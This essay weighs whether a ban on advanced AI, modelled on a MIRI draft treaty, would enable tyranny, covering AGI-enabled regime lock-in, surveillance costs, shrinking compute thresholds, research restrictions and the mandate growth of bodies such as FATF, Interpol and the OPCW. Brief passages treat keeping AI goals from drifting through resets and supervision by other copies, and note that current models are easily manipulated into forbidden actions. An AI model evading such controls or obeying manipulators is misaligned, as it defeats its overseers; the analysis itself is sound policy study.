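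One proposed solution to succession is to put the founder's aims into software. An AI that had learned those aims in detail would not age, and the institution running it could store copies around the world and repair damage with error-correcting codes. The AI's aims might still change as it learned new things. To guard against this, the institution could start fresh copies of the original whenever it faced a hard decision, brief each copy differently and compare their answers. It could also reset its working AIs often and have less experienced copies supervise them.

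AGI would also free rulers from depending on human agents. Coups succeed when soldiers and guards join them or stand aside. If machines that obeyed the ruler did the fighting, policing and administration, no general or bodyguard could bring the regime down (though the same machines could help a small group seize power). Ending the dependence on people probably matters more than immortality. Finnveden and colleagues mention an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer.

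Finally, AGI could watch everyone. They estimated that computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent when they wrote. At that price, one AGI watcher per person would cost about $88,000 a year, or $700 trillion for eight billion people, around six times what the world produces in a year. They expect the cost of computing to fall far enough to make this affordable, and they think a dominant regime could manage with much less surveillance anyway.

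The scheme requires somebody to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime would need only an easier version of the solution, because its AIs would not have to be smarter than people or outperform unsafe competitors. They admit that they cannot rule out every way an AI's goals might drift. Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called this claim one of the weakest points in his own case, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap, but nobody has built the kind of AI it discusses.

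A ban that kept AI below this level everywhere would also deny these tools to tyrants, but only if it bound the people who enforce it. A faction that captured the ban authority would control the monitored data centres and have a stronger motive than anyone to exempt itself. The MIRI draft already allows its Technical Body to grant exceptions to the training limits. If the faction built advanced AI, it might lose control of it, which is the risk the ban was meant to prevent.

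A ban would also help existing rulers a little, because it would halt technical progress in one important field, and new technology has helped upset old regimes. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution afraid of change could halt technical progress altogether.

### Would today's AI be enough?

Finnveden and colleagues concede that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for extreme stability. The MIRI draft would leave plenty of such AI in place. Its inspectors would check whether anyone was training a forbidden model, not whether the police were using an old one to read people's messages. In their notes on the definition of AI, Scher and colleagues give image recognition as an example of "obviously-safe" systems that the agreement should not cover. It is safe in the sense that it won't lead to superintelligence, but police also use it to pick out faces in a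 crowd.

The limits on training would not hinder censors either. In March 2025, TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* described a database of 133,000 texts for a language model that flags sensitive material, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. TechCrunch could not establish who had built the system. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per model parameter for each token, or word fragment. If the texts averaged 500 tokens, training a 70-billion-parameter model on all of them would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a three-hundredth of the threshold above which the MIRI draft requires any supervision.

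OpenAI described a similar case in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). The company had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to search Western social media for calls to protest against China's human rights record. The users claimed to send their findings to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The tool appeared to run on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, so no treaty could recall all the copies.

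A ban on advanced AI would do little to stop rulers from monitoring what a whole population says, because existing language models can already read transcripts at low cost. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a population of 16 million. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens, and in 2025 the cheapest commercial models could read a million tokens for around ten cents. At that price, reading everything said in East Germany would cost about $12 million a year, although recording and transcribing it would cost far more.

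The best measurement of how much AI helps rulers comes from China in the 2010s. Police tend to buy AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would mislead. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, some kinds of weather make local protests more likely. This effect was weaker by a quarter for each standard deviation of additional facial-recognition AI the police had already bought, and by about half where they had bought cameras as well. AI that other government departments bought made no such difference. The police also hired fewer new officers in the year after buying AI.

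The estimate for AI without cameras is rather imprecise, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. They measured protests, but most dictators are removed by insiders. Popular uprisings and public pressure together account for about a fifth of the falls in Svolik's data. If AI halved the risk from those two causes, a regime's yearly risk of falling would drop from 2% to about 1.8%. If AI halved the risk from all causes, the yearly risk would be 1% and the regime's median life about 69 years. To give the regime an even chance of lasting a thousand years, AI would have to remove more than 96% of the risk.

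Iran's government uses machines for surveillance, but it still depends on men who are willing to shoot. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the government was using drones and facial recognition to catch women who broke its dress code. This did not prevent nationwide protests the following winter. In January 2026 the government cut off the internet, and its security forces killed thousands of people.

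A ruler could use the same tools to watch his generals, which might protect him better than watching the public. But whoever runs the system becomes dangerous to him. The head of the KGB helped remove Khrushchev in 1964, and South Korea's intelligence chief shot the dictator Park Chung-hee in 1979. Giving the job to today's AI would not make it safe, because a plotter could manipulate the AI. Scher and colleagues point out that people can fairly easily get current models to do what their developers forbid.

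Using machines to read people's messages also doesn't fully solve Wintrobe's dilemma. People who know a machine is listening will watch what they say, and officials can give it false figures, as they did with Mao. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could even make autocrats' mistakes worse, because it learns from data distorted by fear and censorship. Still, a ruler who can search everyone's private messages knows more than Ceaușescu did.

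With today's AI, then, a tyrant could watch people far more cheaply than before, but he would still grow old and still need people to enforce his orders. This may not be true with later models, and a ban would leave in use whatever models existed when it took effect. Models have already improved a good deal since the MIRI draft came out in November 2025. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained an AI that could do catastrophic harm in use, limits on training will no longer be enough. Governments would also have to control how people use AI, which would take more invasive measures. Delaying a ban could therefore give rulers better tools of repression and a stronger reason to monitor everyone.

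## How intrusive would enforcing an AI ban have to become?

Enforcement of a ban might have to tighten even if nobody involved wanted more power. The MIRI draft limits the computing power allowed in training runs and unmonitored hardware, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less, so a fixed limit would become less effective over time. Enforcers would then have to either lower the limit, which means inspecting smaller and smaller machines, or stop the research that weakens it, which means monitoring people.

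### Why a fixed limit weakens

At 50% utilisation, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need about four years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. (Scher and colleagues give two years, because they assume a less precise number format in which the chips run twice as fast.)

Now suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year. To give the same assurance after t years, the hardware limit would have to fall to

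L(t) = 16 ÷ r^t

If algorithms become r times more efficient each year, work that needs 16 H100-equivalents today would need 16/r^t after t years. That is less than a single chip once t exceeds ln 16 ÷ ln r, which takes about 2.5 years at the MIRI draft's r of 3 and just over a year and a half at an r of 6. The ceiling on training weakens at the same speed. After about two years of threefold progress, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 FLOP today, the level at which the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill begins.

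A ban may not always need the same level of assurance, because its limits start with a margin of safety. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. Sixteen chips running for four years would fall short by a factor of 10,000, and if methods improved threefold each year, closing that gap would take more than eight years. Nobody knows the real figure, which is why Scher and colleagues set their limits low.

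### How fast the computing needed is falling

The threefold rate comes from earlier work by Anson Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023. Their work covered only pre-training, the long first stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates of three to four times a year. More recent estimates tend to be higher and much less certain.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale to compare 179 models that had not all been tested on the same ones. They describe their estimates of efficiency gains as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Their method assumes that a single number can capture a model's capabilities, which they admit is not true.

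MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, its author tracked the least computing any model had used to reach it. That minimum fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the author averaged the levels. For the following year, the author expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

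*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of this literature in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a range of 1.1 to 300 times a year for the published estimates. The author's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Where the rate comes from | Limit after one year, in H100-equivalents | Time until the limit is below one chip |
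|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of the intervals from Epoch AI and MIRI | 8 | 4 years |
| 3× | The MIRI draft | 5.3 | 2.5 years |
| 6× | Double the draft's rate | 2.7 | 19 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.6 | 14 months |
| 20× | MIRI's forecast | 0.8 | 11 months |
| 60× | MIRI's highest estimate | 0.3 | 8 months |

The highest rates probably overstate the danger from small clusters. They measure how little computing developers need to match a capability that someone else has already reached. Developers often do this by distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing. Under a ban, people could still distil existing models, but the results would not be far more capable than those models.

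Some of the measured progress may also depend on ever larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this advantage keeps growing with scale, some of developers' recent gains came from larger training runs, and such gains would stop once a ban kept runs from growing. The evidence is thin, because the experiments ended at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10^23. From these results, Epoch AI calculates a rate of progress of about 2.2 times a year. Even at that rate, the limit would fall below one chip in about three and a half years.

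The disagreement over rates affects how soon the problem would arrive, but by almost any published estimate it would arrive within a few years if research continued. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

### Smaller machines or less research

One response is to keep lowering the limits. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose that a panel of experts revise them regularly. The panel would test new models and could lower the limits when a model reached a given level of performance with less computing than before. This is sensible, but every gain in efficiency would then bring more machines under control.

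Inspectors would soon be unable to keep up as the limit on unregistered chips fell. Scher and colleagues' plan for locating chips expects clusters of 10,000 H100s to be registered on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by the tenth day, clusters of 100 by the hundredth, and clusters of 16 in the second year. It lists single chips as "Never". If progress cut the number of chips needed threefold each year, a limit of 16 would have to fall below two by the end of the second year. Inspectors would then need to start looking for pairs of chips at about the time they found the last 16-chip clusters.

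Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If this growth continued for ten years, the capacity of one H100, which cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, would cost about $2,300, the price of a good home computer. A limit of one chip would then apply to ordinary households. Scher and colleagues agree that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if research continued, but they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be morally wrong to try.

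They therefore choose to restrict research, including research into better AI chips. These restrictions would have to be very effective. If the limit starts at 16 chips and must not fall below one for thirty years, enforcers would have to hold progress to less than 10% a year, compared with 200% if it triples every year. With a spare factor of 10,000, as in the example above, they could tolerate about 36% a year. A single breakthrough could use up much of the allowance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, and a gain of that size would lower a limit of 16 chips to about two.

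### What the research ban would ask of people

Article VIII of the draft restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered machines, more efficient AI chips and new ways to make them. The Technical Body would classify each kind of research as controlled, which governments must monitor, or prohibited. Governments could not let anyone fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities. Scher and colleagues also want the option to restrict other approaches to AI, including brain-inspired ones, if those approaches start to look promising.

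Under Article IX, a national agency in each country would be responsible for knowing the researchers who work near the boundary, telling them where it lies, and punishing violations. It would also provide a secure place to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. Scher and colleagues think penalties may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might consider extending the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

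The draft adds international checks to these national ones. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighbouring fields, and the researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. The Technical Body could track where these people work. The United States and China could station permanent auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. American nuclear power plants already have two resident government inspectors each, but those inspectors check a reactor, whereas the auditors would have to judge what a company's staff were trying to discover.

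How intrusive all this becomes depends heavily on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues offer several estimates:

- People critical to frontier AI development: probably hundreds.
- Technical staff of the top AI companies: about 5,000.
- People who attend the top AI conferences: about 70,000.
- Employees of the most relevant hardware companies: about a million.
- People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI: millions or tens of millions.

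The East German secret police had one full-time employee for every 176 citizens. At that ratio, fewer than thirty officials could watch the 5,000, while watching ten million people would take about 57,000. If a regime were confined to the first three groups, its targets would lose some of their freedom to publish and choose their work, but most people would never encounter it. Extending it to everyone with basic skills would make it a system of mass surveillance.

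The smaller numbers are based on the assumption that progress comes from a few experts. Epoch AI's survey, drawing on arguments by the researcher Beren Millidge, suggests that most progress may come from better data. The draft's definition of AI methods includes selecting and generating data, so its controls might have to cover the large workforce that produces and cleans it. But a law can work without constant surveillance of everyone it covers. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey because they want legal, respectable jobs, and a ban on funding and publication would make secret work much less rewarding.

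### The case for expecting pervasive surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if an invention let small groups destroy civilisation. He imagined "easy nukes", nuclear explosives that anyone could make from simple materials. Among billions of people, some would use them. Punishing the culprits afterwards would not help, so governments would need what he called preventive policing, the ability to stop almost every attempt before it succeeds. As an extreme case, he described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers intervene when they see something suspicious.

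Bostrom warned that a system capable of such control would create a risk of totalitarianism even if its builders never meant to use it that way, and he did not recommend building one. But his argument gives critics of an AI ban a strong reason to worry about how far enforcement would go. As long as superintelligence requires thousands of specialised chips, governments can look for data centres. If someone could build it on a home computer, it would resemble Bostrom's "easy nukes", and governments would have to monitor homes to enforce the ban.

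Some critics think enforcement would be intrusive well before then, because inspectors may have to look at an owner's work to find out what an AI chip is doing. The chip can run many different programs, most of them legitimate. Inspectors can control uranium, by contrast, without knowing what anyone does with the electricity it generates.

The draft's partial answer is that inspectors could hinder training without reading anyone's files by requiring slow connections between groups of chips. Ordinary use could continue because, with current methods, chips that merely run a model exchange far less data than chips that train one together. Inspectors could instead rerun a sample of the owner's computations, but that would reveal much more. Slow connections would no longer hinder training if someone found an efficient way to train over them, so even this relatively private form of monitoring depends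 on the research ban.

### The case for stopping early

Defenders of a ban answer that inspectors could track new chips from the factory instead of searching homes for them, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes a machine needed to produce them. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimated that about three factories produce all the main processors for AI chips.

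This answer works well for future chips but less well for those already sold. Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. They estimate that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, so hidden stocks should lose value. But owners often replace chips because better ones come out. A ban on chip research would remove that reason, so some hidden chips might stay useful for longer.

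The defenders' other answer is that governments should stop research early, while it still depends on a small number of people. If efficiency stops improving, the limits can stay where they are, and enforcers never have to extend their monitoring from data centres to people's homes. On this view, delay is what leads to mass surveillance. The argument is sound, but it depends on governments being able to verify compliance with the ban, which Scher calls one of the weak points of the plan. According to the draft's own commentary, a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, which intelligence agencies could easily miss.

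Watching researchers would also achieve less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Inspectors would then have to detect anyone using an existing model to improve AI, which Scher expects to be much harder. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to make this a serious concern. A government signing such a treaty now would have to check whether that is still true.

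If people evaded the research ban, an authority would not necessarily start monitoring every home. It might find this impossible, or its members might refuse. Scher and colleagues accept that world leaders could one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of ending the agreement. A failing ban could collapse instead of becoming harsher, a possibility critics sometimes overlook. Collapse would remove this danger of tyranny but bring back the danger from AI.

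### What would show which side is right

The most useful measurement would be the capability of the best model that developers can train each year with a fixed amount of computing, say 10^22 FLOP. The draft lets the Technical Body test models from permitted training runs partly for this purpose. If the gains fell to a few per cent a year once the research ban took effect, the limits could stay in place for decades and the defenders would be largely right. If the gains continued at about threefold a year, the critics' prediction would come true within a few years, or the ban would fail. The tests could miss progress that people kept secret, so a finding of slow progress would be less conclusive than a finding of fast progress.

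Governments could test detection before signing an agreement. One agency could hide clusters of 16, 100 and 1,000 chips, and another could try to find them using only the powers the draft agreement would grant. If the searchers found the small clusters from sales records and tips, enforcement could remain fairly narrow. If they could find them only by reading private messages or searching homes, enforcing the draft's hardware limit would already require the kind of surveillance that critics fear, even before algorithms improved.

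## Do international enforcement bodies outgrow their mandates?

An enforcement body might also grow for reasons other than technical progress. Several international bodies now do far more than their founders asked of them, and the reasons vary widely. How much this matters depends on the kind of growth. Officials may take on more tasks, or national governments may use a body's decisions to do more to individuals. It would be much more serious if a body acquired its own police or soldiers, because it could then use them against the governments that created it.

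### Two theories of why mandates grow

In *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore treat international organisations as bureaucracies that can act independently of their member states. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they argue that officials have authority because they apply impersonal rules and know more about their subject than the governments that employ them. This makes their power look like neutral service and lets them define problems in ways that call for their own help. Their earlier article, *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, uses development as one example. Once the term had come to include basic needs and the restructuring of whole economies, international officials had grounds to place advisers in governments and to regulate family planning.

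*Rules for the World* argues that officials can do harm without seeking power. It reports that staff at the UN refugee agency came to see returning home as the proper solution for refugees and sent people back to places that were not yet safe.

The rival account, principal-agent theory, comes from economics and starts from the governments that delegate authority. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the giver can take back. Officials may do less work than governments want, or steer policy towards their own preferences, and governments try to prevent this by choosing, monitoring and punishing them. Officials with wide formal powers may therefore have little real independence. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, for example, could choose which sites to visit, but the United States and other Security Council members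 pressed them hard for particular results. Mandates can also grow under this theory, but mainly because powerful governments want them to.

*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026) used 630,500 job postings from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024 to test what drives expansion. Job postings show what staff work on, which can differ a good deal from what the founding treaty says. After climate change and AI became prominent issues, organisations whose most powerful member made the issue a priority expanded into the new field, while the others did not. Organisations dominated by the United States also did less work on climate after Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

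This supports principal-agent theory, but Liu's interviews with 14 staff members showed that senior officials often started the new work themselves because they expected their main backer to reward it. Sometimes they went further than the backer wanted. Although the Biden administration favoured international action on climate, it complained in 2023 that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was straying into the issue. A former senior IMF official told Liu that the Fund's mandate had stayed the same, but people had changed what they defined as critical to the economy. An AI authority could stretch its mandate in the same way, since almost any work on computing might have some bearing on superintelligence.

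Liu's study is a working paper, and job postings don't show how much power the new employees will have. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022) comes closer to that question. It compares 16 UN institutions to find the conditions under which officials act against their members' wishes. In one of the two combinations of conditions it found, staffing rules favoured the organisation, governments had delegated a lot of authority, and the mandate was vague. The MIRI draft would also delegate a lot of authority. Its FLOP limits are precise, but its categories of forbidden research leave much more to judgement. The main safeguard is that the Executive Council can recall the Director-General.

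### The Financial Action Task Force and charities

In 1989 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), with 16 members, to stop drug traffickers and organised criminals from laundering money. Governments added terrorist financing to its mandate in 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. By 2019, according to a speech published by FATF (2019), 205 jurisdictions had committed to its standards. Ministers renewed its mandate for fixed periods until April 2019, when they made it open-ended. FATF explained that the threats were "enduring concerns" and needed a lasting political commitment.

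Powerful members wanted this growth. FATF added terrorist financing to its mandate after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a thirtieth-anniversary publication, it credited its American presidency with the open-ended mandate and new standards on virtual assets. It credited French leadership with a Security Council resolution that made one of FATF's principles on terrorist financing binding on all states. *Financial Action Task Force Mandate*, a legal commentary, notes that FATF's own recommendations are not legally binding. But FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and governments try hard to stay off it because foreign banks and investors read it.

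The effects on charities began in 2001, when the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) issued what is now Recommendation 8, telling governments to stop terrorists from using non-profits to move money. According to *Suppression Laundering*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, banks responded by dropping charities as customers, and governments imposed harsh controls that obstructed legitimate work, sometimes by accident and sometimes on purpose. RUSI's *FATF's Recommendation 8* describes how Nicaragua's government has cited FATF's standards while cracking down on civil society. It has closed more than 5,000 organisations since 2018. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law examined five African countries in *How AML/CFT Measures Affect Civil Society* and concluded that measures against money laundering and terrorist financing were restricting civic life there, mostly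 unintentionally but sometimes deliberately.

Daniel Ortega, Nicaragua's president, would very likely have persecuted his critics without FATF. But FATF gave him a respectable reason for doing so, and foreign governments found it harder to object to a law they had asked for in general terms.

FATF has tried to correct this. In 2016 it dropped the claim that charities were particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. It began a wider review in 2021 and revised Recommendation 8 in 2023 to make controls targeted and proportionate. Since 2025 it has also had a procedure for cases in which a government wrongly targets non-profits, according to the Council of Europe's *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*. Charities had waited 15 years for the first change and more than two decades for the procedure.

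### The Security Council's terrorist list

The UN Security Council, whose decisions bind all member states, started its terrorist list to make the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden. In October 1999 it froze the Taliban's funds. It extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates in December 2000, and in January 2002 it dropped the link to Afghanistan, so the list could include people anywhere. The United States led this expansion and proposed many of the names.

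A committee of the UN Security Council's fifteen members kept the sanctions list. Once it had added a name, every state had to freeze that person's assets and stop him from crossing its borders. The committee did not have to show him the evidence or hear his side. Removing a name required all fifteen members to agree.

Youssef Nada, a businessman in his seventies, lived in Campione, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres in Switzerland. After the committee listed him in November 2001, Switzerland stopped letting him cross its territory, so for years he could hardly leave the town. Swiss prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 2005 for lack of evidence, but he remained on the list until 2009.

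The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list in October 2001, and he challenged the freeze of his European assets in court. In 2005 a lower European Union court ruled against him, holding that it had almost no power to review measures that carried out a Security Council decision. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out such a decision, and it annulled the freeze because nobody had told Kadi the case against him. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of reasons and froze his assets again, but a court annulled that decision too. The UN took him off its list in October 2012, after eleven years. In July 2013 the European Court of Justice upheld the second annulment because nobody had produced evidence for the allegations.

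Pressure from such cases improved the system. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. Since 2011, a name the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list unless every committee member objects or one of them refers the matter to the Council. This process protects people on the list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State, but not those on most other UN sanctions lists.

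Defenders of international enforcement can fairly cite Kadi's case as proof that independent courts can restrain it. But he won because judges in a separate legal order were willing to defy the Security Council. The Council created the ombudsperson ten years after the sanctions list, and only after courts had begun to threaten the list's enforcement. An AI authority that kept a register of suspect researchers would need a similar review procedure from the start.

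### Interpol's red notices

Interpol helps national police forces exchange information. A government that wants someone arrested abroad can ask it for a red notice, which goes to the police of all member countries. Interpol cannot arrest anyone, and each country decides what legal effect a notice has. Interpol's constitution forbids political, military, religious or racial activities, so it largely avoided terrorism cases until 1984, when its members agreed on guidelines that allowed it to help.

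The number of red notices Interpol publishes has grown much more than its mandate. It published about 1,400 in 2001 and about 13,500 in 2018, partly because computer systems made requests much easier to file. Most notices concern ordinary criminals, but Russia, China, Turkey and other governments have also used the system to pursue dissidents who had fled abroad.

In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer, when he arrived in Bangkok on his honeymoon. He had criticised a member of Bahrain's royal family, and Bahrain had obtained an Interpol notice against him. Interpol's policy forbids notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled, and Australia had recognised al-Araibi as a refugee. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months.

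Neither theory fits this case well, because Interpol's officials were not redefining crime to enlarge their role and the strongest members did not ask for the abuse. Any of almost 200 governments could use the system for its own purposes, and staff were checking too many requests with too little information. Staff have reviewed red notices more carefully since 2016, but governments can still send each other less formal alerts.

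The MIRI draft would give governments a similar opportunity, since each would keep track of its own researchers. If a troublesome scientist fled, the government could report that they were trying to build superintelligence. Interpol's experience suggests that foreign police would sometimes act on such a report before anyone had checked it.

### How chemical weapons inspectors gained the power to name perpetrators

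The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began work in 1997, mainly to verify that its members destroyed their stocks. From 2014 it investigated attacks in Syria, but its fact-finding team could only establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who. A joint team with the UN could name perpetrators until November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council.

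Britain then called a special session of the OPCW's members, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, more than the required two thirds, to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia and China voted against. The new investigators have since attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force and one to Islamic State.

This case is the best evidence here that an international body can gain powers over the objections of very strong members, since two permanent members of the Security Council opposed the change and lost. But the OPCW gained only a modest power. Its investigators cannot charge or punish anyone, although they pass evidence to a UN body that helps prosecutors. The United States, Britain and France also backed the change, so the vote was more like one group of strong states defeating another than officials defying the states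 they serve.

### Organisations that stall or die

These four bodies are well known partly because they grew. To judge how common growth is, we also need to count the organisations that achieved little or disappeared.

Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. All of them aimed at free trade among their members, so she compared their members' actual trade with what a standard model predicts from the countries' wealth, distance and shared history. She counted an organisation as alive if it was active and its members traded at least as much as predicted. If it still met but its members traded less than predicted, she called it a "zombie". About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

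The measure is rough, since members may trade little for reasons that no secretariat can change. It also misses organisations that have taken on other work. One of Gray's examples, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), never did much for trade but turned to peacekeeping in 1990. Gray argues that organisations stagnate without capable staff and enough independence to use them, and that many have neither. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for example, struggled to fill senior posts partly because few people wanted to live in Georgetown, Guyana, where it is based.

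Between 1815 and 2005, states founded 561 intergovernmental organisations with at least three member states and a permanent office, not counting offshoots of other organisations. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23 years. Of these, 101 merged with another organisation or had a successor, so some of their work continued. Governments dissolved 58, let four expire and allowed 48 to fade away, so 110 organisations, about a fifth of all those founded, ended without a successor.

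A ban authority might last longer than most of these. Global organisations have been much less likely to end than regional ones, and technical organisations have also tended to last. A ban authority would be technical, but it would also deal with security, and security organisations seem to have ended more often, especially during war and upheaval.

Recent events have made it even harder to see international organisations as unstoppable. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, after the organisation's members had approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 that was 21% smaller than first planned. The same month, President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and UN bodies. The UN began the year with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid dues, and its members had agreed to cut about 2,900 posts. Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in *When is Withdrawal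 from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's end, but the exit of a region's dominant power can prompt reform and even bring countries back.

None of the four bodies whose growth worries critics was on Trump's list of 66 organisations. Governments hostile to international organisations may still keep the ones that help them pursue criminals, terrorists and enemies. Budget crises are therefore a less reliable limit on an enforcement body that great powers find useful than on a health or climate agency.

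### Has any body gained an armed force against its members' will?

FATF, the Security Council's sanctions committee and Interpol all have some power over individuals, but they depend on national banks, border guards and police to exercise it. A few other international bodies have had armed personnel.

- The European Commission of the Danube, which the great powers set up in 1856 to keep the river's mouth open, had its own ships, police and courts. Its founders meant it to last two years, and it lasted about eighty. But the great powers kept extending it because it served their trade, and it lost its position in the late 1930s when the Western powers lost their influence in the region.
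- ECOWAS sent troops into Liberia's civil war in 1990. Most of them came from Nigeria, its strongest member, which had pushed for the operation. In 2023 ECOWAS threatened to invade Niger to reverse a coup but never did. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the organisation in January 2025.
- Frontex, the European Union's border agency, began in 2005 as a coordinator of national border guards. Since 2021 it has had uniformed officers on its own payroll who may carry weapons. EU governments and the European Parliament voted for this, and the officers need the host country's authorisation to use force.

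The UN operation in the Congo came closest to being a force that operated despite opposition from strong members. The Security Council sent troops in July 1960 to help restore order after independence. In February 1961, with the Soviet Union and France abstaining, the Council allowed the troops to use force as a last resort to prevent civil war, and they later fought to end the secession of the province of Katanga. The Soviet Union demanded that Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld be dismissed, and both it and France refused to pay for the operation. At its height, the operation had almost 20,000 troops, but they belonged to national armies, and the United States supported the operation and paid a large share of its cost. The last troops left in 1964, with the UN deep in debt.

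No international body appears to have acquired an independent armed force against the will of its strongest members. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because few bodies have enforced anything important. If only twenty were comparable to an AI authority, and each had a 14% chance of acquiring such a force, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them did (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

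The historical record therefore suggests that inspectors are unlikely to revolt, and that the greater concern is what strong governments do with an inspectorate they control. FATF and the terrorist list grew because powerful members wanted them to, and the people harmed had little say in either. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council decides by consensus, so nobody could outvote the United States or China the way OPCW members outvoted Russia. Those two governments could also agree to widen the mandate, and they would already have the soldiers to enforce it.

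## Why did nuclear non-proliferation not produce a tyranny?

Nuclear non-proliferation is the closest precedent for the kind of ban that MIRI proposes. Great powers use an international inspectorate, and sometimes their own air forces, to keep nuclear weapons out of most countries' hands. In more than fifty years, this has led to sanctions and wars, but not to a world tyranny. How much that should reassure us about AI depends on what prevented a tyranny.

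### How the regime works

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons because each had exploded one before 1967, but they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

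Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count it, seal it and watch it with cameras. The IAEA reports that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 of these checks, known as safeguards, at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is small for an organization that covers the whole world. Its *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for verification. Members refused to raise the total even in line with inflation, and many pay late. *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of a year's dues. The agency has only a few hundred inspectors, who spent just over 14,000 days in the field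 in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about forty inspectors on an average day.

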